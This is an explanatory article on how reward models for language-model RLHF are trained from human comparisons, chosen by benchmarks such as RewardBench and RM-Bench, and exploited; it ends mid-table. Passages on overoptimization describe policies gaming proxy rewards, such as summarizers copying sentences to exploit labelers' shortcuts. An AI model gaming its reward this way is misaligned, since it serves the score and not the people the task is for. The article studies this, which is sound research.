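# Reward models learned from human preferences: how they are trained, chosen and exploited in language-model training

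## From human comparisons to a trained text generator

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgments, usually records of which of two responses a person preferred. They then use its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. A built-in weakness is that training pushes the language model toward high scores, which are only estimates of what people want.

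### Why people compare responses instead of grading them

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but it can't check in the same way whether a summary is faithful or a piece of advice is sound. For summaries, researchers long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much wording a machine's summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of hired labelers, who picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained only to imitate human examples. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than a coin toss, for the better summaries produced by a model trained on human feedback.

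Training a model to imitate human text requires no score, but it penalizes the model in the same way for inventing a fact as for choosing a different synonym. The model also learns from the careless examples along with the good ones.

The remaining option is to ask people, who can either grade each output, say from one to ten, or compare outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in tests on synthetic tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already reached a similar view using short video clips of simulated robots and games. Comparing is also easier than demonstrating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi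 and Sun, 2026) points out that there is no single correct example of tone or creativity to copy, but people can often tell which of two attempts shows more of the desired quality.

Comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 73% agreement between pairs of labelers on a much wider range of instructions. A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better one is than the other, or whether either is any good.

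### One prompt through the pipeline

One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used came from someone planning a wedding, whose mother had left years before. The writer was days away from looking at dresses with their future mother-in-law and was afraid of breaking down in tears. They were also finding the bridal party hard to organize. The task was to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

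The pipeline starts with a language model pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained it further on Reddit posts paired with summaries written by the original posters, from a filtered collection of 123,169 posts. The fine-tuned model can produce many plausible summaries of the wedding post, because it assigns a probability to every possible response, and two draws from that distribution usually give different texts. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over responses is called a policy. The model before reinforcement learning is the initial policy.

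Next, a person chooses between two sampled responses. One summary of the wedding post described doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party could get things done. This was slightly inaccurate, since the writer never quite expressed doubts about trying on dresses. The other summary was accurate but left out most of the post, mentioning only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. Of seven labelers, four chose the first and three the second. The researchers selected this case because it was hard, but it shows how a label can omit both the disagreement between labelers and the flaws in each summary. A prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one make up a preference pair, and the team released 64,832 of them.

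The researchers built the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned model, adding an output layer that produces a single number. They trained it so that the gap between two summaries' scores matches the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other; a four-to-three split corresponds to a gap of about 0.29. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each labeler by asking them to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

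Then reinforcement learning begins. The policy generates a new summary, the reward model scores it once it is complete, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy's parameters. No person reads these summaries, so nobody notices when a score is wrong. A reward model saves labeling costs by applying what it learned from a small number of human judgments to far more responses. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human-labeled samples to support training on 2 million texts from the policy.

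Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and refitting the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where labelers preferred the policy trained with continuing data collection 71% of the time. It made little difference for simpler stylistic tasks.

### The objective and a single training step

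The standard objective has two parts, a reward to raise and a distance to keep small:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the initial policy. The reward model's score, r, is the proxy reward, because it stands in for true quality. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that the trained policy's typical response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

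The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat the policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model, varying only β. The policy moved 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05. Their final large model used 0.05 and moved 14 nats, so its average penalty was 0.7 units of reward. On the log-odds scale, a difference of that size corresponds to a two-to-one preference.

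The penalty has two purposes. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model was fitted, where its scores are more likely to be right. The objective also has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out along with their own results:

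π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Under the ideal policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.05, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes about seven times as likely relative to the other as it was before. Small errors in the reward can therefore greatly change what the policy generates.

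Nobody can compute this ideal policy over all possible texts, so developers move toward it in small steps with policy-gradient methods. Suppose the current policy generates four summaries of the wedding post, which score 2, 3, 3 and 4, for an average of 3. A policy-gradient step changes the parameters so that the tokens of the summary scoring 4 become slightly more likely in their context, and those of the summary scoring 2 slightly less likely. The two summaries with average scores don't affect the step. The policy then generates new summaries and the process repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

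Algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how they limit the size of a step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used in the early RLHF work on language models, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in recent recipes, uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and usually divides each response's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation.

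### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This takes a lot of compute, because the policy must generate n responses for every answer, but it is simple, and researchers often use it to study a reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning.

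Choosing the best of several draws shifts the distribution of responses just as training does, and the size of the shift has a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Everything the initial policy might write can be ranked by reward, with u denoting a response's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1, and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws gives the formula. At n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It then grows slowly, reaching 5.2 nats at 512 samples and 10 nats at about 60,000.

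Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. To show how far off it can be, they used a model with only two equally likely outputs. The true divergence for that model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of advice but not for a yes-or-no answer.

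However, distances in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies with equal average reward to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the initial policy.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and true quality

Both methods optimize a measurement, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite the law in its common form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model may rank ordinary responses quite well, but optimization selects for the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high by mistake.

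Testing this properly would take many new human judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a small model's score, called the proxy reward, and treated the large model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth. With enough optimization, the gold reward rose and later fell.

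Gold reward makes such experiments affordable, but it is not human judgment. Human judgment can also miss true quality, meaning how well a response serves the task's purpose. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers that mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers significantly preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but did not prefer them to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned their shortcut. The researchers also warned that asking the same labelers to evaluate the finished system could not expose this kind of fault.

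### From Atari games to the recipes of 2026

The method began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in 2017 to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents learned from human choices between clips one to two seconds long, with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a KL penalty. After it was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations of a text in a requested style to the original model's 86% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries and worked much more closely with their labelers. Summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model were preferred to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size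 trained only to imitate people. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the pipeline to general instructions with InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors. Labelers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Learned reward models are now used alongside other sources of reward. *Direct preference optimization* drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. When a program can check the answer, many developers use that check as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program is cheap to run, returns the same score every time and leaves fewer loopholes for the model to exploit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning uses only such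 checks. Every prompt in its training set had a programmatic test of correctness, and its developers wanted to avoid the noise of a learned score.

Open-ended helpfulness has no such test. Rubrics offer a middle way. As *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains, a judge scores a response on several written criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Developers also still use reward models fitted to preferences in full training recipes, though they disagree about where to put them.

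*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses a learned reward model in the last of its eight stages. The reinforcement learning stages start with mathematics and coding, where rewards are hard to game. Putting the reward model last shortens the time the language model spends training on a reward it can game. The final stage raised the language model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0%. That gain is large but started from a low score, since the official release built on the same base model scored 60.3%.

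*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from NVIDIA, reversed this order and began with RLHF, using a reward model of 72 billion parameters and no KL penalty. RLHF came first because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning in the later stages. The two recipes differ in base model, reward model and data, so their results cannot show which order is better. The two teams agree more closely on which prompts a learned reward should handle. Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF stage after an early run that included mathematics prompts lost 2% on a competition benchmark. Chang and colleagues excluded instruction-following and tool-use prompts because their reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

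## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

To get a single score from a language model, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token. For a prompt x and a response y, the rest of the network computes a long vector φ(x, y), often its internal state at the end of the response. The new layer takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

The vector has 4,096 entries in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. Training usually adjusts the weights η together with the rest of the network. The output becomes meaningful only when a loss function ties it to human choices.

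### From a choice to a loss

The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. One way to derive it is to imagine a noisy judge. A labeler's impression of each response equals its reward plus a random error, and the labeler picks the response with the better impression. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give the result when the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve:

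P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal rewards giving 0.5. Because differences in reward add, the model also carries the strong implication that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If labelers prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they should prefer A to C by six to one.

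Maximum likelihood then chooses the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one σ term for each preference pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimize. For a single pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

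Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. A training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, each with a gradient weight of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, the weight would be 0.73, and the step would move both scores in the opposite direction.

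Pairs that the model already orders confidently therefore have little influence if they are labeled correctly. At a gap of 4, the weight is only 0.018. If that pair is mislabeled, the weight is 0.98, so a wrong label has about 55 times the influence of a correct one. When every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training has no natural stopping point. Developers limit the gap by training briefly or by penalizing large scores.

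### Only differences between scores count

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Adding a different constant for each prompt does not change it either. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore provide no information about whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a mediocre answer to an easy one.

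Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt is harmless in the main uses of a reward model. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average, and in the ideal KL-penalized policy the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It matters when a developer keeps all training examples that score above a fixed threshold, because the threshold may be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

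It also means that an average reward of 5 from one reward model is not necessarily better than an average of 3 from another. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward in theory, as log-odds, but noisy labels shrink the fitted gaps between rewards and long training can widen them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *RewardBench 2* when they compared how different reward models scored the outputs of eight language models on 977 prompts, so they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did, a slight but statistically significant bias.

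### Who supplies the labels

Early projects relied on hired labelers, who often disagreed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open reward models from Skywork AI, gives more recent figures on agreement. The team relabeled pairs from its own human-verified set by several methods. People without AI tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, and language models guided by similar human-labeled examples matched 93% and 84%. The annotators who made the verified labels could use search engines and language models, so the comparison favors methods with the same tools. The figures also don't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree.

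The effect of labeling errors depends on whether they are random or shared by many labelers. Suppose 90% of people prefer one response and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded share falls to 82% and the fitted reward gap between the responses shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the preferred response still scores higher. A bias that many labelers share, like the suspected preference for copied text in Ziegler's summaries, is harder to fix because collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove it.

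Malik and colleagues also deliberately trained bad reward models by reversing preferences in the training data. The worst scored 6.1% on their benchmark, and PPO training against it lowered a policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to 38.0. Another scored 42.0% but still raised the average to 56.4, while good reward models raised it to about 60. A flawed reward model can thus improve a policy, though one trained on badly corrupted labels can make it worse.

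Many developers now get most of their labels from language models. For example, the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that labels from language models guided by human examples often cost 10 to 100 times less than full human annotation. But a reward model fitted to one language model's labels also learns that model's biases. The same researchers found strong biases that differed between language models, so they combined votes from several.

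Which model wrote the responses also matters. On-policy pairs contain responses from the current policy, whose text the reward model will have to score. These pairs are expensive because they go out of date as the policy changes. Most public collections are off-policy, with responses from many other models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried generating fresh responses to their collected prompts but gave up because of the cost.

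There is some evidence that reward models work better when their training comparisons include responses from the model being trained. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with reward models built on the same Tulu model. Those fitted to Tulu's preference data produced policies averaging 59.5 to 60.7, while those fitted only to an older Skywork collection produced policies averaging 57.0 and 58.5. The Tulu data included responses from the policy's starting model, but it also shared its prompts with the PPO runs, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

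### Building Skywork-Reward-V2

By mid-2025, open reward models had become very similar. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on the original RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, shared a base model or had highly similar training data. More public data did not help by itself. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, below the 69.4 for one trained on the best single dataset. The team therefore focused on improving the labels and kept the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

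One project gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, then curated them in two stages. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models labeled each pair with the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then verified a portion of the pairs, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and check code by having it run. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

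In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs. They then searched the unverified pool for similar pairs, retrieving eight for each pair the reward model got wrong and three for a pair it got right with 70% confidence. Language models labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples, and the researchers used the results in the next round.

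The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers kept pairs whose original label agreed with the best reward model from the first stage and had language models judge the rest. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a second check. This left 26 million pairs. In a sample of the filter's decisions, people agreed with 86% of those to keep a label and 92% of those to reverse one.

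The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6.

Several ablations, experiments that remove or change one component, indicate where the gain came from. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, but 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. After eight rounds of the first stage, the full method averaged 83.0, compared with 74.5 for the same procedure without human guidance and 72.2 for the uncurated data.

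Most of the benefit of human annotation came from giving people the means to check their answers. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. The average rose to 72.1 with written descriptions of each pair, and to 74.2 with search, language models and the full checking procedure.

The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. A Llama 3.1 policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Training it against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 40.9, while training it against an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters raised it to 34.4. However, the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better. The results are therefore strong evidence for careful checking where one response is clearly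 better, but much weaker evidence on questions where people reasonably differ.

### Base model, data mix and number of epochs

Skywork's comparisons mostly vary the data. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the same code, varying the starting model, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) as well as the preference data. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, where the main task is to pick the one good response out of four. The table gives the average score of the best run for each combination, with the Tulu data, the older Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs, or both.

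| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 76.1 |

Combining the Tulu and Skywork datasets gave the best average score for every starting model on which the researchers tried both. This differs from Skywork's finding that pooling all public datasets lowers the score, probably because both datasets here had already proved useful in training. The two datasets had different strengths. When training started from the Tulu model after supervised fine-tuning, the Tulu data gave 74.3% on spotting factual errors, against 62.9% for the Skywork data. On telling relevant answers from off-topic ones,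 the Skywork data gave 93.7% and the Tulu data 71.3%.

The starting model mattered about as much as the data. All the models in the Llama and Tulu rows descend from Meta's Llama 3.1, but with both datasets, scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions ranged from 64.9 for the pretrained model to 72.8 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Abilities from earlier training also carried over. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, scored up to 71.6% on the mathematics portion, compared with 69.9% for the much larger Llama.

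Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch sometimes helped. At a moderate learning rate, a Tulu reward model scored 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At a learning rate about seven times higher, the score fell with each extra epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. Eight of the 18 best combinations used two epochs. Because they reported the best run for each combination, differences of a point or so may reflect chance.

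### When labelers want different things

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality, but people often disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who gave the label or what instructions they had.

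Their main example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well-off and gain 1 unit of benefit from essay tips and nothing from grant information. The other 20% gain 10 units from grant information and nothing from the tips. Grant information has a higher average benefit than the tips (2.0 against 0.8). But the fitted reward is higher for the tips, by log 4, or 1.39, because 80% of comparisons favor them and each person's choice counts equally, however much they stand to gain.

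Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here means a response's average chance of winning against the others. With more than two responses, this ranking does not simply follow the majority either. Suppose labelers compare a brief answer, a detailed answer and a padded version of the detailed one. Sixty percent want brevity and rank them brief, detailed, padded. The other 40% want detail and rank them detailed, padded, brief. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the results are as follows.

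| Response | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against padded | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer the brief one to it. Without the padded answer in the comparisons, the brief answer's reward would be 0.41 higher than the detailed answer's. Which answer gets the highest reward therefore depends on which other responses the labelers saw.

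Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that scores put the responses in the same order as their average win rates. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the two orders match. If developers first reduce each split vote to a majority label, the result shifts toward the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. In the example, that would put the brief answer first.

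A reasonable defense of Borda counting is that it favors responses most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and the detailed answer is nobody's last choice. Giving extra weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that the fitted order matches the order of average benefits when the variation between people is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. The orders may not match when some responses matter far more to one group. They proved that, in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

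The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real network shares parameters across all responses, which can cause another failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees which is better. A single set of weights must fit all the comparisons, and larger or more numerous ones can outweigh the unanimous pair. The proof constructs a case of this but doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

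Mixing aims in the comparison data measurably affects the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which labelers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested the fitted reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. The model trained on both was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness and scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

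Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by a scalar reward. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so it predicts even splits where the real ones are two to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the cycles tend to arise in near ties and subjective tasks, which limits their effect on objective questions.

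### Proposed replies

The simplest change is to train on the share of labelers who preferred each response instead of the majority's choice. This keeps more information, but a Bradley-Terry model can only represent disagreement as a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards, so it gives two nearly identical responses the same zero gap as two very different ones that split labelers evenly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of possible rewards for each response, so that a wide spread can signal disagreement. In the better version of their method, judging responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of the distribution, cut the preference for harmful jailbreak answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The pessimistic estimate helps here because the training data already contained objections to the harmful answers.

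A spread learned only from comparisons is hard to interpret because, as Fang and colleagues point out, multiplying all the average rewards and spreads by ten leaves every predicted preference unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two labels per response, which record whether it meets a low and a high quality threshold. The probabilities of meeting the two thresholds are enough to determine the response's average reward and spread. The method improved reward modeling and later policy training on four datasets where labelers were divided. But the extra labels in those experiments came from other reward models or from judges' scores, so any errors in those sources could carry over.

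Other proposals collect more information from each labeler. When labelers split evenly on a comparison, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with firm views. A second answer from each person can distinguish these cases, because members of a camp choose in a consistent pattern. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes a related case for asking people about three responses at once. Developers still have to decide how to weigh the groups they find.

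Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that handles near-duplicates by giving less influence to responses clustered with similar ones. In the example above, the detailed and padded answers would each get less weight. The method requires a measure of similarity between responses, and the result depends on which measure is chosen.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scalar reward with a model of which response people prefer in each pair. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Training approximates this by having the policy compete against versions of itself. For the cycle of A, B and C, the resulting policy gives each response a third of the time.

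Halpern and colleagues also find that when labelers' choices closely track their own benefit, the worst-case loss of average benefit is at least about twice as large for the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward as for Nash learning. Nash learning achieves the best guarantee possible with one comparison per person, but it doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example, the brief answer beats each alternative 60% to 40%, so the policy would always give it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues instead for policies that represent groups in proportion to their size.

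Most open reward models still use a single Bradley-Terry score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose it for simplicity and ease of comparison, and noted that their curated data could also train models that allow cyclic preferences.

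## Choosing a reward model by benchmark accuracy

A developer with several candidate reward models could train a policy against each one and keep the best result, but every trial would need its own reinforcement learning run. Developers usually compare the candidates' ranking accuracy on a fixed public set of labeled comparisons instead. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labeled better. On a recent benchmark, this takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion, according to Malik and colleagues.

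Choosing a reward model by benchmark accuracy works only if the models that do well on the benchmark also produce good policies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this correlation among the properties of a strong benchmark. Each of the main benchmarks since 2024 was designed to fix something that weakened the correlation.

### From RewardBench to Preference Proxy Evaluations

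Developers used to test reward models on leftover pairs from earlier RLHF projects. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), labelers disagreed so often on those pairs that accuracy could not rise much above 60 to 70%. The paper introduced 2,985 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, on which random guessing would score 50%. In each pair, one response is better for a clear reason, such as code without a bug or a refusal to help with something dangerous. The older test sets still counted toward the overall score, at half the weight of the other sections. Of more than 80 models, the best scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on chat and 76.8 on harder chat. Many of the rejected responses in harder chat look polished but answer a slightly different prompt.

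A reward model could order many of these pairs correctly without judging their content. In one chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the worse ones. In mathematics, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model that only scored shorter solutions higher would do well on such pairs.

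*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these clues by using GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs. One example is a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but one reward model gave the two versions almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. It scored a longer version of the false sentence higher, at 4.66.

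The benchmark also includes each response in three styles, which are concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" covers the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best overall average, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% on hard accuracy. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred the more elaborate response to the correct one. A high hard accuracy can also reflect the opposite bias. A model called SOLAR scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons but only 57.5% on the easy ones, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, which suggests that it favored plainer text.

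The RM-Bench paper tested whether the benchmark predicted training results, using four reward models and the policies that PPO had produced from them. RM-Bench scores correlated with policy performance at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The abstract calls the 0.55 correlation strong, but with only four reward models it could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07).

To develop Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies with RLHF, collected human preferences on the results through a large crowdsourcing platform, and looked for the benchmark measurements that best matched those preferences. They report this work in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their summary, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, describes two collections: 16,038 human-labeled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots'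 answers, and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all with verifiable correctness labels.

PPE reports 12 metrics because the best one may depend on how the reward model is used. LMArena's summary suggests that accuracy may suit training, which requires ranking individual responses. Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, may be better for ranking whole language models.

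PPE's second collection draws its prompts from five tests, including the mathematics test MATH, that developers also use to evaluate finished policies. Malik and colleagues see a risk that a reward model chosen for its accuracy on these prompts will look better on those tests than it would on new ones.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of them from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that none of the 1,865 appeared in 20 widely used evaluations.

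| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
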